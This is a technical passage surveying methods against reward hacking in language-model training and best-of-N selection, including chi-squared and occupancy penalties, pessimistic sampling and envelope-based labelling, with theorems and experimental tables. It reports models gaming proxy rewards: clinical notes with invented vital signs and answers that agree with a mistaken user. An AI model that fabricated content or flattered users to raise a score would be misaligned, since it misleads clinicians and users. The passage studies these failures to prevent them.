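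A small χ² also limits how much a policy can improve. If the base policy does something with probability p, the new policy can do it with probability at most p + √(χ² · p(1 − p)). With χ² = 4, a type of response that the base policy gives 1% of the time can become as common as about 21%, while one it gives once in a million draws can reach at most about 0.2%.

Making that rare response appear half the time takes a χ² of about 250,000. With a proxy gain of 2, the bound would then be positive only for a correlation above 0.99999. The guarantee therefore helps only if the base policy already does the right thing reasonably often. Laidlaw and colleagues' corollary also implies this, since it guarantees a near-optimal result only when the base policy is near-optimal.

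This objection is correct, but it matters less for some uses than others. A pretrained language model's samples often include good answers, and training mainly has to make them more common. The bound is no help for a task that the model almost never solves. A developer could train in stages, using each improved policy as the next base, but would have to measure the correlation again on each new policy's responses.

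### Penalising where a policy goes instead of what it does

For tasks with many steps, the χ² in the theorem compares occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure is the share of time it spends taking each action in each situation, with later steps counting less. The usual RLHF penalty instead compares action probabilities at each step.

Small changes in action probabilities can add up over many steps. Suppose the base policy leaves a good state with a 1% chance at each step, and the new policy leaves it with a 2% chance. The KL divergence between the two action distributions is only 0.004. In a construction by Laidlaw and colleagues with a discount factor of 0.99, this change reduces the time spent in the good state by a third. They use it to prove that no penalty on action probabilities from a very broad family, including KL and chi-squared, can guarantee an improvement in true reward.

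The two kinds of penalty are the same when a language model answers a single prompt, but they differ for agents that use tools or hold a conversation, where the environment's responses are partly random.

Occupancy ratios cannot be computed directly, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish the two policies' behaviour and derive the ratio from its output. They then use PPO to train the policy on the proxy reward minus the penalty. They call the method occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO).

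Besides the traffic simulator, the experiments covered lockdown decisions in a simulated pandemic, insulin doses for simulated diabetes patients, and a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes. The pandemic proxy omits political costs, the insulin proxy emphasises the price of insulin over health, and the tomato proxy adds a bonus for standing in a sprinkler. The table gives the median true reward over five runs. The "state" and "state and action" columns show results with chi-squared penalties on occupancy.

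| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | State | State and action | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −2.18 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.68 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −54.7 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.07 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

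Without a penalty, every policy ended up far below the base. The KL penalty on actions prevented most of the damage but brought almost no improvement in the pandemic and insulin tasks, whereas the occupancy penalties improved on the base in all four tasks. Most of this benefit comes from using occupancy, since a KL penalty on occupancy came close to the chi-squared results in traffic (−1.25) and insulin (−48.9) and did slightly better than chi-squared in the pandemic task. Chi-squared had a large advantage only in the tomato grid.

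The pandemic results also show how staying near a weak base policy can limit improvement. The best chi-squared policy achieved only 16% of the improvement gained by training on the true reward, compared with about 85% in traffic and insulin.

In a fifth test, on a chatbot scored by a gold reward model, the score rose from a base of 16.37 to 16.94 with a chi-squared penalty and to 16.81 with a KL penalty. The difference between the two penalties is smaller than the spread between runs of the KL method. In all five tests, the researchers chose the penalty weight that gave the highest true reward, which a developer usually can't do.

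### Optimising against the worst reward of a given correlation

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train against the worst true reward that has correlation ρ with the proxy. They find this worst case exactly. In standard deviations, the true gain is at least

ρ · (proxy gain) − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − (proxy gain)²).

With ρ = 0.8, a proxy gain of 2 and χ² = 4, the sharper bound guarantees an improvement of 1.6, compared with 1 for the older bound. With χ² = 25, the bounds are −1.15 and −1.25. For a positive proxy gain, both reach zero at the same χ², so they certify the same policies as improvements, but the sharper bound guarantees a larger improvement.

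The researchers compared their max-min method with ORPO in the same five environments. The worst-case columns are in standard deviations, with the base policy at zero, and leave out situations the base policy never reaches.

| Environment | Base, true reward | ORPO, true reward | Max-min, true reward | ORPO, worst case | Max-min, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
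| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Insulin (true reward in thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Chatbot | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

Max-min training improved the worst case in every environment, often by a large factor, but the worst case is what it optimises. On true reward, it beat ORPO in two environments and lost in three. Part of the difference comes from better estimates of the occupancy ratio. Liu and colleagues found that the original ORPO trained its second network too little. With longer training, ORPO reached −11.06 in the pandemic environment, almost the same as max-min.

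All the worst-case values are negative, so the theorem certifies none of these policies. A policy that copies the base has a worst-case gain of zero, so an exact solution of the max-min problem can't score below zero. Either training missed the optimum or the estimated ratios were badly off. The true reward did improve in all five environments when measured, but the theorem didn't guarantee that improvement.

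Results also depended heavily on the assumed correlation, ρ. The researchers trained max-min policies for nine values of ρ in each of the first four environments, and in 23 of the 36 settings the true reward was lower than the base policy's. With ρ = 0.1, the policies did worse than the base in all four environments, even though assuming a low correlation should be cautious because it strengthens the penalty. Liu and colleagues attribute such results to excessive caution, but excessive caution alone would have left the true reward at the base policy's level.

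A variant assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, which rules out many far-fetched worst cases. Its worst-case gain was 0.20 in the traffic environment and 0.65 in the pandemic environment. But in both, the true reward included a feature that the proxy lacked. When the researchers allowed for such features, the worst-case gains fell to −0.12 and −0.17.

### Estimating the correlation

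In a simulation, researchers can compute ρ because they know the true reward. When the true reward is unknown, Liu and colleagues suggest obtaining it for a sample of the base policy's behaviour and using the lower end of a confidence interval for the correlation. For a language model, this means asking people to grade responses. If the correlation between proxy rewards and grades is 0.8 across 100 responses, the standard 95% interval runs from 0.72 to 0.86. Using the lower end reduces the guaranteed gain in the worked example from 1 to about 0.84.

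Laidlaw and colleagues also show that a reward model's correlation with the true reward is at least 0.8 if its mean squared error is at most 20% of the true reward's variance. But measuring that error requires the same kind of grades.

Random mistakes by graders tend to lower the measured correlation, which makes the estimate conservative. Biases that the graders share with the reward model, such as a preference for long answers, raise it. Rare errors are harder to detect. If the proxy overrates one response in a million by 1,000 standard deviations and has a correlation of 0.8 with the true reward on all the others, the overall correlation is about 0.57. A sample of 100 responses would almost certainly miss the overrated one.

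## Best-of-N selection with an imperfect reward model

A developer can run best-of-N selection exactly as the theorem describes, whereas most regret bounds for trained policies assume an exact optimum that real training only approximates. In the best-of-N paper, Huang and colleagues prove regret bounds for this method and test it on mathematics and chemistry questions with known answers, so the theory can be compared with measurements more closely than for any training method.

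The analysis takes the reward model as given and considers one prompt at a time. The selector can sample responses from the reference policy and has access to each one's score and probability. The only information available about the true reward is an upper bound on the reward model's mean squared error (MSE).

### Why no selection method can do without coverage

The first result applies to every selection method, however clever and however many responses it draws. For any value of C from 16 up to the largest that any policy can have, there is a true reward, consistent with the MSE, and a comparison policy with a coverage coefficient of at most C, such that

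regret ≥ ¼ · √(C · MSE).

The proof uses a reward model that scores every response 0. The method learns nothing from these scores, so it must settle on some policy π without knowing what is good. An adversary then picks the true reward. The most harmful choice within the MSE limit rewards responses that the comparison policy gives more often than π does and penalises those it gives less often. The regret is then

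√(MSE · S), where S is the sum of (comparison probability − π)²/π₀ over all responses.

It remains to show that S is at least C/16, and there are two cases.

- If π has a coverage coefficient above C/8, the adversary uses the reference policy itself for comparison. S is then π's coefficient minus one, which is more than C/8 − 1 and therefore at least C/16 when C is 16 or more.
- If π's coefficient is C/8 or less, the adversary picks a comparison policy whose coefficient lies between C/2 and C. S is then at least C/8.

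In other words, a method that moves far from the reference may be moving towards worse responses, and one that stays close may be missing better ones. The scores can't distinguish these situations, and drawing more responses only produces more scores. With an MSE of 0.0001, the bound is 0.01 for C = 16 and 0.25 for C = 10,000. (The construction doesn't keep true rewards within a fixed range, as the rest of the paper does, so it gives the adversary slightly more freedom.)

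### The two terms in the best-of-N bound

For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constant factors, the regret of best-of-N is at most

C · log(1/√MSE)/N + √(N · MSE),

provided N is at least a constant times C · log(1/√MSE). The search term on the left falls with N because more draws make it likelier that a good response is among them. The error term on the right grows with N because more draws also make it likelier that a badly overrated response is among them.

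The error term arises because best-of-N makes no response more than N times as likely as it was under the base policy π₀. The search term comes from comparing best-of-N with a hypothetical selector that has access to the comparison policy. This selector goes through the N draws and accepts each with probability (comparison probability)/(M · π₀), or with certainty if this ratio exceeds 1, where M is a cap chosen for the proof.

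1. Accepted responses follow the comparison policy, except where it makes a response more than M times as likely as the reference does. The comparison policy gives such responses with a total probability of at most C/M.
2. The selector accepts none of the N draws with probability of about e^(−N/M). Setting M = N/log(1/√MSE) reduces this to about √MSE and turns C/M into the search term.
3. Best-of-N takes the highest score among the same draws, so its proxy reward is at least as high as the imaginary selector's.
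4. Moving from proxy reward to true reward adds the reward model's error under both policies. This is of order √(C · MSE) for the imaginary selector and at most √(N · MSE) for best-of-N.

The table gives both terms for C = 16 and an MSE of 0.0001, with all constants set to 1.

| N | Search term | Error term | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.84 |
| 600 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
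| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.01 |

With a typical error of 0.01, the bound is lowest at about N = 600 and vacuous at N = 10,000. At the best N, the bound is of order (C · MSE)^(1/3), ignoring a logarithm, while the lower bound for all methods is of order (C · MSE)^(1/2). Halving the best-of-N bound therefore takes an eightfold reduction in MSE, compared with a fourfold reduction at the lower bound's rate.

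A better proof could not close this gap. Huang and colleagues show that for every N there is a problem with small C on which best-of-N has regret of order MSE^(1/3), up to logarithms. The problem may depend on N, so a good N may still exist for any particular prompt, but knowing C and the MSE isn't enough to find it.

Best-of-N has a better guarantee under uniform coverage, where the comparison policy never makes a response more than U times as likely as the reference does. The search term becomes e^(−N/U), which falls much faster as N grows, so a far smaller N is enough and the best bound is of order √(U · MSE), again up to a logarithm. With U = 16 and the same MSE, 74 draws give a bound of about 0.10 instead of 0.37.

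For a question with right and wrong answers, U can be as small as C. If the model answers correctly one time in 16, the natural comparison policy is the model restricted to its correct answers, which makes each of them exactly 16 times as likely, so C and U are both 16. In other cases, U can be far larger than C. The policy that raised a one-in-a-million response to one in a hundred had a C of about 101 but a U of 10,000.

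### Inference-time pessimism, step by step

In best-of-N, the single number N controls both how widely the method searches and how strongly it trusts the scores. The alternative that Huang and colleagues propose, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the two. It applies the chi-squared penalty from χPO without any training, by sampling from the policy

π = π₀ · max(0, (score − λ)/β).

This policy maximises the average proxy reward minus β · (C − 1)/2. A smaller β means more trust in the scores. The normalising constant λ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and the policy never returns responses that score below λ.

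1. Draw N responses from the reference policy and score them.
2. Find the λ for which max(0, (score − λ)/β) averages exactly 1 over the draws. Sorting the scores makes this quick.
3. Give each response the weight max(0, (score − λ)/β), which estimates how much likelier the new policy should make it.
4. Let M = (1 − λ)/β, the largest weight any response could have. Go through a set of draws, accept each with probability weight/M, and return the first one accepted.
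5. If no draw passes, return one more draw from the reference policy.

In the earlier example with one overrated response, ordinary responses score 0.5, and a bad response that the reference policy gives 1% of the time scores 1. With β = 0.1 and many draws, λ is 0.405. The weights are 0.95 for ordinary responses and 5.95 for the bad one, so the pessimistic method returns the bad response about 6% of the time, compared with 99.3% for best-of-500. Its true reward is 0.47, below the reference policy's 0.495, but drawing more responses does not lower it further.

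Rejection sampling (step 4) needs few draws because the weights never get much larger than 1/β. In this example, it accepts a response after about six draws on average. Sampling from the exponential tilt in the same way could take on the order of e^(1/β) draws, which is about 22,000 for β = 0.1.

### The exact sense in which more samples cannot hurt

For rewards between 0 and 1, the regret of InferenceTimePessimism is at most a constant times

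√(C · MSE) + β · C + MSE/β,

provided N is at least a constant times (1/β) · log(1/(β · √MSE)). The term β · C is the cost of penalising the comparison policy, and MSE/β is the remaining risk of overoptimisation. Setting β = √(MSE/C) makes all three terms equal, and the bound then matches the lower bound for all methods up to a constant.

With C = 16 and an MSE of 0.0001, the best β is 0.0025 and the bound is 0.12, compared with 0.37 for best-of-N under the same kind of coverage. But the method needs about 4,200 draws instead of 600, again with constants set to 1. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can achieve the optimal rate in general with far fewer than 1/√MSE draws, which is 100 here.

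Once N passes the threshold, drawing more responses only brings the output closer to a fixed target policy, so for a given β the same bound holds for every larger N. Huang and colleagues call this property scaling-monotonicity. Performance can still decline as N grows if the method did better than the bound at a smaller N, but it can't fall below the level the bound guarantees.

The guarantee also depends on choosing β well. In the same example, β = 0.1 makes the β · C term 1.6, and β = 0.0001 makes the MSE/β term 1, so the bound is vacuous in both cases. As with χPO, the best β depends on quantities that a developer normally doesn't know. Still, a developer can increase N without retuning β, whereas in best-of-N increasing N creates the risk.

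### What happened with 8,192 responses

The main experiments used about 1,000 grade-school problems from GSM8K, the college mathematics and chemistry questions in MMLU, and 512 harder problems from MATH. For each question, the researchers generated about 20,000 responses and repeatedly drew smaller samples from them. Four open reward models, with roughly 1.4 to 8 billion parameters, scored the responses. The true reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.

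The table gives results for Phi-3-Mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, at N = 8,192. The figures are percentage changes relative to the accuracy of a single response, not percentage points. Standard errors are about 1 for GSM8K, 5 to 6 for MMLU and 4 for MATH.

| Questions | Method | OASST (1.4B) | Gemma-RM (2B) | Llama-RM (3B) | ArmoRM (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Best-of-N | −5.61 | 4.10 | 12.12 | 13.12 |
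| GSM8K | Pessimistic | 0.87 | 5.61 | 12.03 | 12.44 |
| MMLU | Best-of-N | −5.61 | 7.57 | 25.41 | 16.20 |
| MMLU | Pessimistic | −0.71 | 14.29 | 24.48 | 21.12 |
| MATH | Best-of-N | 3.32 | 15.36 | 41.74 | 21.72 |
| MATH | Pessimistic | 3.41 | 18.36 | 41.47 | 26.72 |

Best-of-N and the pessimistic method differ most clearly on GSM8K with OASST, the weakest reward model. Best-of-N reduced accuracy by 5.61%, so drawing 8,192 responses and keeping the one with the highest reward was worse than taking the first. The pessimistic method avoided this loss, but its 0.87% gain is within one standard error of zero. With the two largest reward models, the methods were close on GSM8K, and many of the other differences are not statistically significant.

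As N increased, the accuracy of best-of-N with OASST rose and then fell, as the bound predicts, while the pessimistic method's accuracy rose and stayed up. This supports the form of the theorem but not its numbers, because the experiments compare accuracies with one another and not with a calculated bound. The pessimistic method's accuracy also dipped slightly at low β, where the method more often accepted nothing and fell back to best-of-N, which the researchers had used in place of step 5.

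Huang and colleagues suspect that the methods performed similarly because answers were either right or wrong. In that case the two kinds of coverage coincide, and the theory predicts that best-of-N is nearly optimal for a well-chosen N. But the table uses N = 8,192 throughout. With an MSE of 0.0001, the error term at that N would be 0.91, so the theory allows for a severe failure that did not occur with the better reward models.

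A more direct explanation is that their errors were less severe than the worst case. For one GSM8K problem, the researchers plotted the scores of all responses from a small Gemma model. ArmoRM's highest score for a wrong answer was below its highest score for a correct one, so with enough draws best-of-N would always get this problem right. In such a case, pessimism has nothing to correct and can make selection worse. With Mistral-7B as the base model and ArmoRM as the reward model, best-of-N improved GSM8K accuracy by 63.69% and the pessimistic method improved it by 53.19%. With OASST as the reward model, best-of-N reduced the same base model's accuracy by 12.10%, while the pessimistic method improved it by 4.15%.

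The comparison also favours the pessimistic method in one respect, because the researchers report its result at the best β but didn't choose the best N for best-of-N. Choosing β or N by accuracy requires knowing the right answers.

### Tuning best-of-N instead of replacing it

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026), which shares a co-author with the earlier paper, argues that best-of-N had been judged by the wrong standard. It measures success by win rate, the share of comparisons in which the selected response has a higher true reward than a fresh response from the reference policy. It measures the reward model's quality by pairwise error, how often the model disagrees with the true reward about which of two reference responses is better. Multiplying all the reward model's scores by 10 changes the MSE but not the pairwise error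 or the response that best-of-N selects.

Best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal for win rate up to a logarithmic factor. The hard cases for average reward involve rare responses with extreme rewards, which matter little for win rate because a narrow win counts as much as a huge one. The same property limits what the result implies about harm, since a policy that is slightly better nine times in ten and disastrous the tenth time has a win rate of 90%. Sriraman and Block also show that a small pairwise error gives no guarantee about average true reward.

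The win rate also has to be measured with the true reward. If the proxy reward is used to score the comparisons, best-of-N beats a reference response in N/(N + 1) of them. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) points out that this can happen while the regret grows like √(N · MSE).

Too large an N still causes overoptimisation under the new standard, because the bound contains the product of N and the pairwise error. Sriraman and Block instead draw N responses and return a random one from the top N/M, which is simpler than rejection sampling. No response becomes much more than M times as likely as in a single draw, however large N is. With M = 10, this method returns the overrated response from the earlier example about 10% of the time, even with a million draws. Sriraman and Block also construct cases in which the chi-squared method has many times the win-rate regret of this one, with both tuned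 as well as possible. M still needs tuning, and they expect ordinary best-of-N to remain the standard choice when N doesn't have to grow.

Tuning N is easier when the average true reward under best-of-N has a single peak. If the true reward rises with the proxy score up to some point and falls after it, which is the usual picture of overoptimisation, the average either moves in one direction as N grows or turns exactly once. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) states this for any bounded true reward, which is too general. Suppose that the true reward is 1 for responses whose proxy score ranks between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.01%, and 0 for all others. The average true reward is then 0.40 at N = 1, 0.60 at N = 3, 0.01 at N = 100 and nearly 1 at N = 100,000, so it turns twice.

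Khalaf and colleagues use the single turning point in HedgeTune, an algorithm that looks for the best value of N using responses with both proxy and true scores. They also tune soft best-of-N, which picks one of the N responses at random but favours high scores. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested soft selection on models that control robots, using 75 candidates. No single setting was best for both safety and task success under every type of scoring error, and the benefit was modest.

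### Penalising unfamiliar responses

The chi-squared penalty depends only on how far the whole output distribution moves from the reference, so it restrains good and bad departures equally. Yu, Wu and Block (2026) consider this too conservative in *From Curiosity to Caution*. Their method, called caution, lowers the scores of individual responses that appear out of distribution for the reward model.

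Caution trains a small network, the predictor, to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical responses from the base model. The predictor's error should be low on responses like those it was trained on and high on others. The method subtracts a multiple of this error from each response's reward score and selects the response with the highest result. The name contrasts the method with curiosity methods in reinforcement learning, which use the same kind of error as a bonus for exploring new situations.

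The theorem covers a simplified linear setting. Each response is a normally distributed vector, and both the proxy and the true reward are weighted sums of its coordinates. The true reward depends only on certain familiar directions, and all of the proxy's error comes from the other directions. If the error has the same variance as the true reward, best-of-N achieves 71% of the best possible average reward at every N. Caution achieves a share that approaches 100% as N grows, because its shortfall stays bounded while the best possible average reward grows like √(log N).

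In this setting, the true reward of best-of-N rises with N, though more slowly than it could, much as in Gao and colleagues' model with normally distributed noise. The result therefore doesn't explain overoptimisation. The theorem shows that caution can remove a constant inefficiency, but not that it can prevent a decline in true reward, which the experiments test.

The experiments used a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, an OpenAssistant reward model and up to 512 draws. The predictor used only responses to GSM8K training problems. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first at the best N and then at N = 512.

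| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Reward model with caution | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |
| Caution alone | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

On GSM8K, caution removed most of the decline. At N = 512, accuracy was 81.1% with caution and 71.5% with the reward model, a difference of 9.6 percentage points, or a relative gain of 13%. Yu and colleagues report a relative gain of 15.5%, but they compare caution's best accuracy with the reward model's accuracy at N = 512.

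On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model worked best. On BigBench-Hard, which contains reasoning problems from outside mathematics, the combined method still lost 7.5 points between its best N and 512. Part of caution's advantage may come from formatting. The instructions asked for the final answer in a particular form, but the reward model scored long solutions higher whether or not they used it. Adding caution moved a wordy, wrong solution to one problem from 1st to 996th out of 1,000, and a short, correct solution to another from 976th to 1st. A penalty on unusual responses would help in such cases even if it detected only the missing format.

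### The scope of each theorem and experiment

| Method | What the theorem assumes | What it guarantees | What the experiments covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | Any pattern of reward errors with a given MSE | Regret of order (C · MSE)^(1/3) at the right N, or √(U · MSE) under uniform coverage | 8,192 draws, five base models, four reward models |
| InferenceTimePessimism | The same, with β set from C and the MSE | Regret of order √(C · MSE) for every large enough N | The same, with β chosen for the best result |
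| Caution | Linear rewards, normally distributed responses, errors only in unfamiliar directions | A share of the best possible reward that approaches 100% | 512 draws, one base model, mainly one reward model |

The theory predicts that InferenceTimePessimism has the largest advantage over Best-of-N when uniform coverage is much worse than average coverage, but the main experiments didn't include such a case. The paper suggests grading whole proofs instead of final answers as a possible test. It also reports an experiment on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares open-ended answers, but with only 128 prompts and five repetitions, the results were too noisy to separate the two methods.

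The theorem about caution covers a different version of the method from the one that succeeded in experiments. In the theorem, the predictor learns to imitate a network with random weights, whereas in the successful experiments it learned to imitate the reward model's own features. On GSM8K at N = 512, Yu and colleagues measured accuracy of 81.0% with the reward model's features, at most 74.9% with random targets, and 71.2% without any penalty. The theorem also assumes that the predictor trains only on responses with no unfamiliar component. In the experiments, it trained on ordinary samples from the base model, which can include responses that the reward model scores too highly.

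## Choosing which outputs humans should label

Penalties and selection rules take the labelled data as given and limit what the optimiser does with the resulting score. Dandapanthula and colleagues treat coverage as something a developer can design. Their October 2026 paper starts from a cheap judge, such as a language model with a scoring rubric, and asks which outputs experts should label so that the corrected judge is safe to optimise. The protocol has four steps:

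1. Choose a labelling distribution ρ and draw n outputs from it.
2. Have experts give the true reward R of each output.
3. Use these labels to recalibrate the judge's score j, for instance by rewriting its rubric. Call the new score r.
4. Train the base model π₀ against r.

Many developers label the base model's own outputs in the first step. These rarely include the unusual outputs that a judge overrates and that training later makes common.

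### How the labels enter the regret bound

The theory assumes that training against a score f produces the exponential tilt π_f, proportional to π₀ · exp(β · f). Here β is the inverse of the KL weight, so a larger β means stronger optimisation. Regret refers to the KL-penalised objective, the average true reward minus KL/β. Theorem 1 gives

regret ≤ (β/2) · (coverage factor) · (variance of R − r under ρ).

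The variance is the recalibration error. Each score on the straight line from r to R, r_t = (1 − t) · r + t · R with t between 0 and 1, defines a tilt. The coverage factor is the largest ratio of a tilt's probability to ρ's, over all outputs and all t. It works like the uniform coverage coefficient, with ρ in place of the reference policy.

The proof is short:

1. For exact tilts, the regret equals KL(π_r, π_R)/β.
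2. As t goes from 0 to 1, the tilt moves from π_r to π_R. Differentiating the logarithm of its normalising constant twice shows that this KL equals β² times the integral of (1 − t) · V(t), where V(t) is the variance of R − r under the tilt at t.
3. No output is more likely under any of these tilts than the coverage factor times its probability under ρ, so V(t) is at most the coverage factor times the variance under ρ.
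4. The integral of (1 − t) from 0 to 1 is ½, which gives the bound.

Halving the typical error of r divides this bound by four but only halves the earlier bound √(C · MSE). The bounds differ because the KL-penalised objective is flat near its optimum, so small errors in the score lower the objective only slightly.

### The envelope distribution

The coverage factor depends on R, which nobody knows in advance. Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore assume a set of plausible scores that contains R, r and everything between them, and they minimise the worst case over this set. E(x) is the highest probability that the tilt of any plausible score gives to output x. The envelope distribution is E divided by its sum, Z.

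For a given ρ, the worst-case coverage factor is the largest value of E(x)/ρ(x). The average of this ratio under ρ is Z, so its maximum is at least Z. Under the envelope, the ratio equals Z for every output, so the envelope attains this minimum. Any other distribution gives some output less probability than the envelope does, so the ratio for that output exceeds Z.

The plausible scores form a ball around the judge. Each has the form j + u, where u has a standard deviation of at most M under the judge-optimised model π_j and a range of at most S. The score that makes x most likely raises x alone, by as much as the two limits allow. With s = π_j(x) and σ = min(M/√(s(1 − s)), S),

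E(x) = s / (s + (1 − s) · e^(−βσ)).

A developer can compute this from the token probabilities of π_j. The envelope gives more probability than π_j does to outputs that π_j rarely produces, with a weight E(x)/s of at most e^(βS).

There are two ways to sample from the envelope. One is rejection sampling, which draws outputs from π_j and accepts each output x with probability e^(−βS) · E(x)/s. The other is to add a bonus of log(E(x)/s)/β to the judge's score and train again. This works because the tilt for the combined score is exactly the envelope.

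Rejection can be very slow. In one simulation with five possible outputs and β = 2, it needed about 240,000 draws per accepted output. Training on the bonus recovered the envelope in every small simulation that used natural gradients, but with a standard optimiser and sampled gradients it succeeded in only 81 of 486 runs at β = 6. This training hasn't yet been demonstrated on a language model.

### A thousand rare bad outputs

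Suppose that the base model gives one good output with probability 0.999, and that K = 1,000 bad outputs share the remaining ε = 0.001 equally. The true reward is 0 for the good output and −1 for the bad ones, while the judge gives 0 and γ > 0. A label corrects the score of the labelled output only, so the experts have to see every bad output. With a failure probability of δ = 0.05, Theorem 6 says:

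- Labels on the base model's outputs leave at least 12 bad outputs uncorrected, with probability 95%, for any n up to (K/2ε) · log(K/(8 log(1/δ))), or about 1.9 million.
- Labels on envelope samples correct all 1,000 with probability 95% once n reaches 2(K + 1) · log(K/δ), or about 20,000.
- Under any labelling distribution, about 1,900 labels still leave at least 12 uncorrected with probability 95%.

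The theorem requires β to be at least log((1 − ε)/ε)/γ, so that π_j gives bad outputs at least half the time. It also requires β to be at least log(2K)/min(2M, S), so that the envelope spreads out enough to reach each of them. With γ = 1, M = 1 and S = 2, these thresholds are 6.9 and 3.8.

The harm from the uncorrected outputs depends on β. For γ = 1, the theorem guarantees that 12 of them have a combined probability of at least 1.2% after training at β = 6.9, 21% at β = 10 and 94% at β = 14.

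Direct calculation for β = 6.9 gives sharper numbers than the theorem and allows a comparison with labels on the outputs of π_j itself.

| Outputs to label come from | Probability of each bad output | Worst-case coverage factor | Labels needed to find all 1,000 with probability 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.0001% | 1,000,000 | 9.9 million |
| Judge-optimised model | 0.05% | 2,000 | 20,000 |
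| Envelope | 0.1% | 1,000 | 9,900 |

Nearly all of the saving comes from looking at what the judge-optimised model produces. The envelope's reweighting contributes only the last factor of two.

Having a single good output also favours the envelope. If a million equally likely good outputs replace it, the envelope spreads its samples over them too, because it doesn't distinguish harmless rare outputs from harmful ones until someone labels them. It then needs about 3.3 million labels, while the judge-optimised model still needs 20,000. In the paper's small-scale simulations, the number of labels needed to remove 90% of the regret likewise rose from 16 to 64 as the number of possible outputs grew from 5 to 17.

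The envelope has a clear advantage when the judge overrates bad outputs by different amounts. In another simulation, the judge scored four bad outputs 8, 5, 3 and 1.5. The judge-optimised model concentrated on the output scored 8, so 64 labels on its outputs left a regret above 3.4, compared with about 4.0 without any labels. With 64 envelope labels, the regret was below 0.2. The researchers set M and S from the true reward in this simulation, which a developer couldn't do.

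### Clinical notes with invented vital signs

In the main experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model wrote clinical notes from transcripts of doctor-patient conversations. The judge, an 8-billion-parameter model, scored the notes for completeness on nine elements, including vital signs, so it gave full marks to notes with a made-up but plausible blood pressure. GPT-5.6 Terra supplied the true reward in place of physicians.

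Each labelling method had a budget of eight notes. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrote the judge's rubric to fix the disagreements that these notes revealed. The researchers then trained the note-writer with DPO. The table shows results after 64 updates, pooled over three runs. The acceptance rate is the target for rejection sampling, and a lower rate means stronger reweighting of π_j.

| Labelled notes come from | Quality (0 to 1) | Notes with three or more invented vital signs |
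|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.651 | 1.6% |
| Base model | 0.589 | 15.1% |
| Envelope, 50% acceptance | 0.630 | 5.7% |
| Envelope, 80% acceptance | 0.666 | 2.1% |
| Judge-optimised model, no reweighting | 0.680 | 0.5% |

After 32 updates, base-model labels and envelope labels (at 80% acceptance) gave almost the same results. After 128 updates, quality was 0.563 with base-model labels and 0.658 with envelope labels, and the fabrication rates were 19.8% and 1.0%. Envelope labels prevented the damage, but their 0.007 gain in quality over the untrained model is well within the error.

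The last row of the table is evidence against the method, because plain judge-optimised outputs did at least as well as the envelope and led to 1.06 fewer unsupported claims per note, a statistically significant difference. Results get steadily worse as the reweighting gets stronger, although the quality differences between neighbouring settings are within the error. The two best methods also had 17 of their 24 chosen notes in common, so the experiment hardly tests the reweighting.

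The advantage over base-model labels also varied between training runs. When the researchers reused one set of labelled notes and its rubric for two more training runs, severe fabrications appeared in 10 of 128 notes with envelope labels and 15 of 128 with base-model labels. In a single run with older and larger models, the difference was much bigger, at 0.19% against 17.38%.

### Agreeing with a mistaken user

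The second experiment matches the theory more closely. A 27-billion-parameter model answered 58 trivia questions after a user had suggested a wrong answer, choosing only between that answer and the correct one. The judge rewarded agreement with the user. The researchers calculated the tilt exactly instead of training the model. The model was wrong 3.1% of the time before optimisation against the judge and 37.7% of the time after optimisation at β = 4.

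With 256 labels, the error was 33.5% when the labelled outputs were drawn from the base model, 4.8% when they were drawn from the judge-optimised model and 2.1% when they were drawn from the envelope. Labelling all 116 answers took an average of at least 14,200 draws from the base model, 1,055 from the judge-optimised model and 450 from the envelope. With a smaller judge, the errors for the judge-optimised model and the envelope differed by at most 0.2 percentage points up to 64 labels.

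The envelope beats judge-optimised labels here by a modest margin. But each question has only two possible answers, so the envelope can't waste labels on the many rare, harmless outputs that it might cover with free text.

### Exact tilts and a ball around the judge

Theorem 1 relies on exact tilts from its first step, but real training may not even be set up to produce one. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) examines how training code handles the KL penalty. The code estimates the KL from sampled responses. If it adds the estimate to the loss and differentiates it directly, the gradient omits the effect of policy changes on which responses are sampled. For the simplest estimator, the remaining gradient averages zero, so the penalty has no systematic effect.

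The version that GRPO popularised also has a biased gradient, so a GRPO run may converge to a policy other than the tilt, however long it lasts. Only one of the four set-ups that Shah and colleagues compared has an unbiased gradient, and it produced better models in their tests on mathematics and science questions.

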